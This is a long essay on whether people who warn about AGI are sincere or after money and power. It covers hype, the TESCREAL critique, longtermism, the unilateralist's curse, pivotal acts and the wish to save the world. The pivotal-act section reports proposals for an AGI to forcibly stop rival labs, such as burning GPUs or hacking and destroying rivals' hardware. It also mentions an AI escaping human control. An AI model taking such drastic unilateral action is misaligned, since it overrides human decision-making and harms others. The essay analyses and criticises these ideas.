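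A company that warns that its software could destroy the world also implies that the software is very powerful, which may attract investors and ambitious engineers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. Newspapers around the world covered a program supposedly too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gained this attention while giving up little. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

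*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds both promise and danger in OpenAI's description of its mission, which calls AGI "an amplifier of humanity" and mentions "massive risks". The paper argues that such language turns the development of AGI into an ethical obligation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) adds that talk of inevitability gives companies authority, because it makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like the next step in human history. It cites the claim in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* that AGI makes "the logic starker and the destination clearer". This criticism applies to labs that say somebody will build AGI anyway, but not to MIRI, whose call for a halt assumes that governments can stop the technology.

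Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims in an alarmed tone. Rob Horning's *The postman always rings twice* recounts Vinsel's example of social media, where critics who said that targeted advertisements controlled people's minds were echoing the industry's own doubtful claims about how well its advertising worked. Vinsel attributed much of this to the research funding available for new technologies. The podcast page for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, on which he was a guest, goes further, describing talk of ruin as what people tell you when they are selling something.

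Vinsel was writing about academics and commentators who believed the industry's publicity. Such critics can repeat hype without making money from the product. The accusation in the podcast's title is that the industry itself spreads the fear. That needs different evidence, because a company can benefit from an alarm it did nothing to start.

An October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect makes a subtler case. It followed the uproar over Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The essay argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, it says, journalists ask the inventors how dangerous AI is and treat their answers as findings. Its example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which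 the presenter could only say "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called a chance of human extinction above 10 per cent within a decade "not unreasonable".

The linguist Emily Bender complained in the same essay about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People in the industry get a respectful hearing whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while journalists ignore outside critics or introduce them as sceptics. Her complaint is fair. A forecast of extinction depends partly on how governments respond to emergencies and how quickly factories can be built, and someone who trains language models may know little about either, despite knowing a lot about what the models can do. This is a reason to consult more kinds of expert, who might also be worried, but it does not show that the people giving the warnings are trying to sell anything.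 Prospect suggests that the technologists now believe their own myth, in which case they are mistaken rather than cynical.

The history also counts against the advertising claim. Yudkowsky began to fear superintelligence in the early 2000s, when nobody had such a product to sell, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which recommends a policy that would end every frontier lab's main business. OpenAI and Anthropic inherited the fear from people like these, so they probably did not invent it to attract customers, though they may have learned to use it for that purpose.

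Warnings can also be bad for business. They give politicians a reason to regulate, and a hospital choosing software is unlikely to prefer a supplier that talks about extinction. The effect depends on the audience. Investors and recruits may find danger exciting, and buyers of computer security tools have a practical reason to want a powerful model, because a model that can find flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. A vague warning about future systems probably helps a company more than a specific admission that its current product is unsafe.

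### The ideology that critics call TESCREAL

The charge of ideology needs the believers to be sincere, which makes it an awkward partner for the charge of advertising. Its best-known form comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, asks why so many companies are trying to build AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but says that money is only part of the explanation. The rest, in this account, is a group of overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article by Torres, explains them in roughly this way:

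- Transhumanism is the aim of using technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that a singularity, the change Vinge predicted, is coming and will help to bring about a far better world.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
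- Rationalism here means the outlook of the rationalist community.
- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

Torres argues that people who want to rush towards AGI and people who are terrified of it share a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of descendants among the stars, but disagree about whether AGI will deliver this future or destroy it. Torres also lists the wish to save the world among the group's characteristics, and quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former colleague of Yudkowsky, who wrote that "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" must save it. Torres says that everything else, including racism and poverty, looks trivial to people who believe this.

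Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They say the movement's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and "centralize power", and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. This advice does not depend on their account of the history.

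### How well the history holds up

These movements do overlap. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the early Extropian scene. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", was an Extropian and later wrote a cosmist manifesto. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk. It would be hard to explain how the first AGI companies got their founders and money without mentioning these connections.

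Torres's account of effective altruism is weaker. Torres describes the movement as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, but it began with charities for the poor. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) makes a more detailed case for the connection. She calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders and funders set out to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. Longtermism did become more prominent in the movement, and some of the movement's leaders hold transhumanist views. The leaders may have planned this from the start, or people who began with malaria nets may have found Bostrom's arithmetic persuasive. Only evidence of what the leaders intended at the time could show that the aid work was a disguise.

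The link with eugenics rests partly on Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It also rests on Bostrom's writing. He sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, and apologised for it in 2023 in terms that Torres considered inadequate. In a paper on existential risks, he mentioned the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and change the species. Torres's article leaves out his statement in the same paper that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it.

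This is evidence about Huxley and Bostrom, and it gives a reader reason to look closely at how their successors use the idea of intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about a programmer who joined a lab in 2024. Many transhumanists also want individuals and parents to make their own choices, whereas governments influenced by the eugenics movement sterilised people by force. Torres calls the voluntary kind "liberal eugenics". Critics can reasonably object that pressure to have "better" children would still harm disabled people, but that objection is about the policy's effects, regardless of who first proposed it.

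*Whose Safety?* (Mírian Silva, 2026) builds on Gebru and Torres and looks for signs of the inheritance from eugenics in published research. The study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, and found that only 8 of 2,182 papers on AI safety mentioned race and none made it central. But it assigned each paper to a single main class and defined research on discrimination as AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racism would rarely count as safety research. Eight is still strikingly low, since a safety paper could mention race without being about it. The result fits the eugenics explanation, but it would also fit if engineers who study how to control a model seldom write about society at all.

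Torres's article also defines "TESCREAList" inconsistently, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. By the later definition, an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong belongs in the same group as Musk. The 2024 paper seems more careful. According to a summary by Globaia, it acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

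James Hughes, a transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites, but accused people who use the TESCREAL label of linking separate ideas as a conspiracy theorist would. They said each philosophy under the label has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They worried that wholesale condemnation would discourage the left from thinking about new technology when it most needed to. They were still making this case in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

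Opponents of Gebru and Torres are right that a left-wing transhumanist who wants free medical enhancement for everyone has little in common politically with Andreessen. The accusation that Gebru and Torres are promoting a conspiracy theory goes too far, because the two rely mostly on public writings and known friendships, and people can influence one another without plotting. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the language that critics such as Torres use about millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. If that origin doesn't prove Torres wrong, Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't prove modern transhumanists wrong either.

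### Present people and future people

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan gives the label more credit than Hughes and Sennesh do. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in voting. The label can help an outsider notice such shared assumptions. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone who accepts one idea under the label accepts them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

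Torres's most serious accusation is that longtermists would neglect or harm people alive today for the sake of a vast future population. Brennan replies that most people already care about future generations, or nobody would accept higher fuel prices to keep an island above water a century from now. On this view, Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

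Counting future lives does not change the comparison between two projects that each reduce a risk of extinction. Suppose one project would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one in 10 million, and another, at the same price, would cut the risk of extinction from climate change by one in 100 million. The AI project is ten times better whether one counts only the 8 billion people now alive or adds Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, because each reduction in risk is multiplied by the same number of people.

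The choice changes when the alternative is to help people who are ill today. Suppose that the price of the AI project would also save 10,000 people from malaria for certain. The two ways of counting give

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 800 lives (people now alive),

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹ lives (future people).

Someone who counts only the living should pay for the malaria treatment, while a strict longtermist should let 10,000 people die. The disagreement here is about ethics, and Torres has identified a real consequence of longtermism.

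In practice, few organisations follow the theory that far. Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism, has divided its money between causes that help people now and causes that mostly help future people. Effective altruists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a repugnant conclusion. Brennan admits that they find it hard to give a principled reason for where they stop. Their restraint offers some reassurance about their behaviour, but it depends on their good sense, which their stated principles do not guarantee.

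Brennan also attacks Torres's own proposals, which at one point included slowing or halting technological innovation. Before modern technology, about half of all children died before age 15, compared with about 4 per cent today. This is a strong objection to halting innovation, but it doesn't show that Torres is wrong about what longtermism implies.

### Baptists, bootleggers and the Antichrist

The claim that would-be rescuers want to rule comes mostly from people who want AI to advance quickly. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that two very different groups can support the same ban. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they believed alcohol was ruining lives, and bootleggers profited from it because it put their legal competitors out of business. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people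 who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its leading companies, turns regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

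If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend all of it. The large company might welcome such a rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

The details of a rule are better evidence of its supporters' motives than their speeches are. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on developers that train the very largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Small start-ups are exempt from these duties, while Anthropic has to comply. A company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to choose that design, though it might gain in other ways, for instance if a modest state law made a stricter one less likely.

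OpenAI's record gives the accusation more support. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company gives up little by asking for a licensing agency that does not exist, and outsiders have good reason to doubt one that does so while resisting an actual law. Even so, the labs do not act as a cartel. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped start a campaign fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the donors.

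Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, put the charge in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, which newspapers reported from recordings, about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules before the end of the world. Thiel argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering peace and safety through a world government. He thought that today the Antichrist would be somebody who wanted to stop science, whereas people in an earlier age might have imagined an evil scientist. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

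Nobody can test the theology, but Thiel's political worry is reasonable. Frightened people do give up freedoms, and Thiel can point to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as an example. It concludes that if technology made it easy for small groups to destroy cities, civilisation might need much stronger global government and constant surveillance of everyone, although it also discusses the danger of tyranny. Thiel is an odd person to raise the alarm, since he was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute and Palantir's products would be useful to a surveillance state.

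The charge reached the White House in September 2026, during the row over Coxon's resignation. Trump posted a picture of himself with the caption "Americanism, Not Effective Altruism!", and Vice-President JD Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" James Poulos welcomed both remarks in an opinion column for the conservative outlet The Blaze (2026). He wrote that the "doomers" propose to save the world from their own creation if everyone else gives them "some form of planetary governing control". He does not name any doomer who has asked for such control.

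Trump's caption sets loyalty to a country against a movement that tries to help people everywhere, but it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous. Vance made a better point. If a company believes its product might kill everyone, the obvious response is to stop making it. The labs reply that somebody else would carry on, but that reply is open to all the doubts about racing. MIRI has been giving the labs the same advice for years, so Vance's remark counts against people who warn about AI while building it, but supports those who warn about it and want everyone to stop.

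### Whom the proposals would empower

People who make the charge have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that he wants to protect from regulation, and Sacks was both an investor and a member of the administration. The column in The Blaze quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said that companies should not release products they consider unsafe and that "We don't need any new laws." Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs and would lose a great deal of money in a slowdown, so if financial interest discredits Anthropic's fears, it also discredits Huang's confidence. Poulos himself called Huang's logic "a bit deceptive", because markets don't always punish companies that sell harmful things.

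A more useful way to judge the charge is to ask who would have more power if a given proposal succeeded.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | Who would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for training the largest models | The licensing agency, and companies that can easily afford to comply | New competitors, and any lab that the agency refuses |
| Published safety plans and incident reports, as in SB 53 | Officials and the public, who would know more | The largest developers, to a small extent |
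| An international halt to superintelligence, which MIRI wants | Governments able to inspect data centres and punish violations | Every frontier lab and its investors |
| A lead in AI for a coalition of democracies, which Amodei proposed in 2024 | The governments in the coalition and the labs that supply them | China and other rivals |
| No new laws, which Huang prefers | Companies that build AI or sell chips | People who want to prevent a harm before it happens |

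Amodei's coalition fits the charge best, because his own company would be among the suppliers. An international halt would create a powerful system of inspection, and Thiel is right to ask who would control it, though it would not be Yudkowsky. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so people can want a halt without sharing the ideology that Torres condemns. Brennan objects that Torres never explains how to enforce a moratorium without the threat of military force. Anyone who proposes a halt has to answer that objection, however modest their ambitions. Some people who fear AI distrust the would-be rescuers as much as Thiel does, and have thought harder about how to limit them.

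### Telling a sincere motive from an interested one

Most of what a lab's leaders say in public is consistent with both a wish to save the world and a wish for money, status or power. A sincere founder would warn about AI and ask for investment to build it safely, and so would a founder who had noticed that warnings attract investors. An outsider can tell them apart only in situations where they would act differently.

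Timing is one clue to whether the wish is sincere, since a person who gave the warning before there was any money in it probably did not invent it for the money. Private messages are another, especially between colleagues who already agree and have no reason to impress each other. A founder who sounds frightened in public but relaxed in private is probably acting. The rules that a company supports are more informative still. A company acting out of self-interest would favour rules that mostly burden its rivals, and would lose enthusiasm when an actual bill restricted its own products. A sincere company would accept outside inspectors with the authority to stop its work, even if its competitors faced nothing similar. One could test for a desire to rule by asking whether the would-be rescuer supports an equally good plan that puts somebody else in charge.

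Sacrifices such as Coxon's resignation are stronger evidence than words, but they are imperfect because someone who gives up a salary may gain fame or the admiration of friends, which some people value more than money. An early warning can also later benefit the person who gave it. Yudkowsky had no product in 2002, but his fears have since brought him readers and influence, which he could hardly have expected at the time.

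One person can act from both fear and self-interest, which Andreessen's division into Baptists and bootleggers makes easy to forget. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. That month he also registered a new AI company, xAI, and a pause would have served his interests by giving him time to catch up. But he had been warning about AI for nearly ten years, and had helped to fund OpenAI because of that concern. Support for a pause that began only after xAI had caught up would have been better evidence of fear than of ambition.

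## Critics who fear AI but distrust would-be rescuers

A sincere rescuer can still do harm by being wrong about what will help. Several writers who think AI may be catastrophic have made this point about their own side. They want people to work on the danger, but they think someone who feels personally responsible for saving the world is likely to act alone, try to control other people, or work to exhaustion. Bostrom is one of these writers, and his calculations about future lives helped create this sense of responsibility.

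### Why the most mistaken group decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which several groups want to serve the common good and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each group estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most groups hold back, but a single group that overestimates the benefit may go ahead. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even though nobody is selfish. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

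Suppose that ten independent groups each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that someone acts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With only one group it would be 10 per cent, and with twenty it would be 88.

Bostrom and his co-authors derived the chance of error from a simple model. Let *V* be the true value of the act, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each group sees *V* plus a random error, and *F(x)* is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens when the error is greater than −*V*. The probability that at least one of *N* groups goes ahead is therefore

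*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the act has a value of −1, each group has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent with four groups and 82 per cent with ten. If the act has a value of −3, the chance with ten groups is only about 1 per cent, so the curse is weak when the harm is large compared with people's errors. Estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, which means that many people's errors must be very large.

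The paper gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which in the paper's account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the Americans would use the bomb offensively. Other physicists may have had the same idea and kept quiet, but that could not undo the effect of one person telling others.

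The model best fits a decision to publish a dangerous AI system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once one developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. The model fits the founding of a lab less well, because it assumes that an act has the same value whoever performs it, and founders claim they will be more careful than their rivals. But if people start labs when they think they would be unusually careful, those who most overrate how careful they would be are the most likely to start one.

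### Deferring to others, and when not to

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can start by sharing what they know, but they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

A group that cannot talk to the others can discount its own estimate of an act's value. Experienced bidders at an auction do this because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the value most. A group considering a risky act should likewise ask what the act is worth, given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a group with no others to consider could act on any estimate above zero. A group that knows of one other should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a group that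 knows of three others only if it is above 1.

People can also keep their own opinion and let somebody else decide. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person. In the example with ten groups, giving the choice to one of them cuts the chance of a harmful act from 65 per cent to 10 per cent. A majority vote cuts it to about one in 7,000, because six groups would have to make the same mistake. American microbiologists agreed to something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, had settled guidelines in February 1975.

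The figure of one in 7,000 depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same essay, they will all act or all hold back, and a vote changes nothing. That is a worry in a field whose early members had read the same few writers.

It also matters who votes. Bostrom and his co-authors noted that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who decided not to found one. It would also leave out the millions of people the result would affect, and Bostrom and his co-authors accept that there may be moral grounds for including them.

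The main objection is that deference can block actions the world needs. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam. Most others with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. When many groups can act alone, good acts become more likely as well as bad ones. If an act is good but each of ten groups has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising that, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do it, and almost no chance that a majority will approve.

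Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that their principle might not have improved matters in the past. They suggested that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Past societies may also have punished dissent so heavily that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial.

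It matters a great deal whether others can undo the act. A government can respond to a leaked document, and readers can ignore a false warning, but nobody could recall an AI that had escaped human control. People who fear AI therefore have good reason to protect whistleblowers while opposing anyone who wants to build a superintelligence on their own judgement. The curse also works in reverse when every party must agree, because one mistaken refusal can block the action. If ten governments all had to approve a treaty to halt dangerous AI, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty would have a 65 per cent chance of failing.

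### One act that ends the danger

For some years, people around Yudkowsky discussed a plan that would have left an enormous decision to one group. They called it a pivotal act, meaning a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. In the version that drew the most criticism, the first group to build a safe AGI would use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the term was defined narrowly on purpose, because people are tempted to stretch it to cover any project that contributes to some larger good. For example, a machine that could tell which mathematical statements have proofs would advance mathematics but would not stop a careless lab.

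Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that one safe AGI would not be enough, because another developer could destroy the world six months later. An AI able to stop every other developer would have to be very powerful, so limited abilities could not be what made it safe. His example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He thought milder uses, such as a chatbot that gave the public scientifically literate arguments, would be welcome but would not prevent the catastrophe.

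In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea that one AI lab should shut down its rivals by force, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that one safe project would not protect the world from the others. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported a forced shutdown. The methods he objected to included hacking rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening them until they stopped.

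Critch argued that a lab with this intention would do harm long before it had an AGI to carry it out. It would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, so other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they gained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rival labs would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder to finish first.

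Critch also thought the supporters of a pivotal act made a simple mistake in assuming that the lab would have to do everything itself. He argued that a company would probably develop other alarming capabilities before AGI, and could show them to influential people outside the industry who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help regulate the technology. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he objected to AI companies doing it.

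Defenders of pivotal acts replied that they had made no logical mistake but were more pessimistic about governments. One commenter wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another thought that most supporters knew a pivotal act would probably fail but considered regulation even less likely to work. In a related discussion, a third defender rejected the rule that heroism never makes a big difference, because someone who followed it would get no warning when they met an exception.

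In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published that June, Critch tried to show that many institutions could together achieve what his opponents wanted a single institution to do. He imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that would disable any computers that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices while different governments installed them. Nobody would change the whole world at once or need to hire people who were prepared to attack their neighbours.

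Yudkowsky asked in a comment who would run these devices and monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that any such plan was frightening, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another reader said that a device that could destroy distant electronics without a nuclear explosion might in practice be a missile. If so, somebody would have to decide whether to fire one into China or Russia because a computer had flagged something suspicious there.

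Critch's argument about intentions still holds after this reply. Even if stopping every dangerous AI requires force, a private lab that plans to use force gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky's questions are also good, and they apply to any government that tries to enforce a halt. The halt his institute now wants would at least rely on states instead of a lab to use force, which is closer to what Critch proposed.

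### A movement that gathers power

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, raised a similar worry about the whole field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, recruits students, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its fears when hiring and awarding grants. It also tries to shape the values of AI systems and to keep some research and models secret. Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness.

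He thought the community went further in this direction than most advocacy groups for three reasons. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps get results. They feel an unusual urgency and responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also concentrate on winning over like-minded elites. The first two reasons follow fairly directly from the wish to save the world. Someone who believes that everything depends on stopping a catastrophe, and that other people won't do it in time, will find it hard to leave decisions to them.

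Ngo warned that societies defend themselves against people who seem to be gathering power, whatever their stated motives. He cited criticism of labs that withheld their models, attacks on billionaire donors, newspaper articles that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement in favour of faster progress and openly available AI. People react this way partly because they cannot check a stranger's motives, and because would-be rulers commonly offer a good reason for wanting power. As AI became more important, he expected people who were much better at winning power struggles to join the fight to control it.

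One reader objected that somebody who asks the government to restrict AI gains little power by doing so. Ngo replied that the public will still react to the effect on the balance of power, since it has no reliable way to tell good intentions from bad ones. Others doubted the comparison with other movements. Environmental groups have also tried to reorganise whole economies, and Ngo gave no measurements to show that AI safety seeks more power than they do. Some readers also found it odd to hear this advice from an employee of a company trying to build the most powerful technology in history.

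A later reviewer gave the essay a score of zero but did not dispute its facts. The reviewer thought that American politics turns almost any prominent issue into a fight between parties, and that this would have happened to AI safety even if its advocates had behaved better. That is a reason to expect hostility even towards a modest movement. But gathering power can still hurt a movement, because opponents can do more damage if they have real examples to point to.

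Ngo suggested that the field should inform the public, help prevent anyone from gaining too much power, and support competent officials, even those not yet worried about AI. He thought his advice about attitude might matter most. Someone who believes it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the would-be rescuer grows more worried and seeks still more control. Ngo proposed the smaller aim of making contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated. This is almost the opposite of heroic responsibility, in which the hero accepts no excuse for failure.

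One weakness of the smaller aim is that a person could contribute excellent research to a society that ignores it, and everyone could still die. Ngo answered that as AI became more capable, more people would become worried enough to help. He was at least partly right, since public concern about AI is now widespread, although many people are worried about something other than extinction.

### Saving the world without the public

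By 2026 others were arguing that a small, clever group had failed even on its own terms. That spring Transformer, a publication about AI, ran *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). The article argues that the field grew up believing that a few very smart people with enough money and computing power could save the world without anyone's help or permission. These people preferred long technical essays and private meetings with officials, and avoided publicity in case it started a race to superintelligence.

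The fear of publicity had some basis. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the article argues that staying quiet left the public debate to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals.

Some insiders had made the same complaint. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts most often named insularity and overly theoretical arguments as the field's mistakes. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." The survey was too small to show what the whole field thinks.

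Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that the law would reflect whichever groups turned up. He wanted AI safety advocates to join forces with people worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. The commentator Anton Leicht disagreed, fearing that a broad movement would win laws on popular subjects and drop the issue of extinction. He also thought it could waste the field's two best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

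The polling partly supports each of them. In an NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI even less favourably on balance than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, so there are many potential allies. But a 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a politician who wanted votes would have little reason to start with it. California's SB 53 shows that experts and advocates can get a law on catastrophic risks passed without a mass movement, though it requires much less of companies than a halt would.

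Even the rationalists who had treated public persuasion as a distraction now attempt it. Soares toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley. They probably did this because other approaches seemed to be failing, not because they had come to believe the public has a right to decide. That right is a separate and better argument for involving the public. Bostrom and his co-authors raised it when they asked whether everyone affected by an act should have a vote on it, and it would still apply if a small group could save the world more efficiently.

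### Guilt and exhaustion

The wish to save the world can also hurt the people who have it. Expected value makes the reason easy to see. Take someone who believes, as in an earlier example, that a career in AI safety will save 8,000 living people in expectation. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year lasts 80,000 hours, so each hour is worth

8,000 ÷ 80,000 = 0.1 lives.

By that reckoning, three hours at the cinema meant the loss of almost a third of a life. Anna Salamon, who ran workshops for the rationalist community, wrote that she had talked with hundreds of people as they came to take superintelligence seriously. She guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer knew whether they could buy hot cocoa when the money might help prevent extinction. Others went to the beach only because rest would help them do more work.

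The calculation is misleading because it treats every hour as equally useful, when tired researchers make mistakes and exhausted ones leave. Suppose someone works 60 hours a week instead of 40, gets 50% more done each year, and gives up after 10 years. She completes 15 years' worth of ordinary work, when a 40-year career at the normal pace would have given her 40. But if she expects superintelligence within five years, the faster pace gives her 7.5 years' worth of work in that time instead of five. People who think time is short therefore have a reason to overwork, but if superintelligence arrives much later than they expect, they will have worn themselves out and done less work overall.

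Soares tried to deal with this in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays he began soon after he wrote about caring for thousands of oiled birds. He compared guilt to a threat, which works only when nobody has to carry it out. Guilt is useful if the prospect of feeling it stops a man from wasting his evening. If he wastes most evenings and feels guilty every time, the threat has failed and the guilt only causes him pain. Soares advised such a person to treat each lapse as information about what goes wrong, and to work for things he cares about instead of things he thinks he should do. He also warned against matching one's mood to the state of the world. Staying grim because the world is in danger provides no useful information and makes the work harder.

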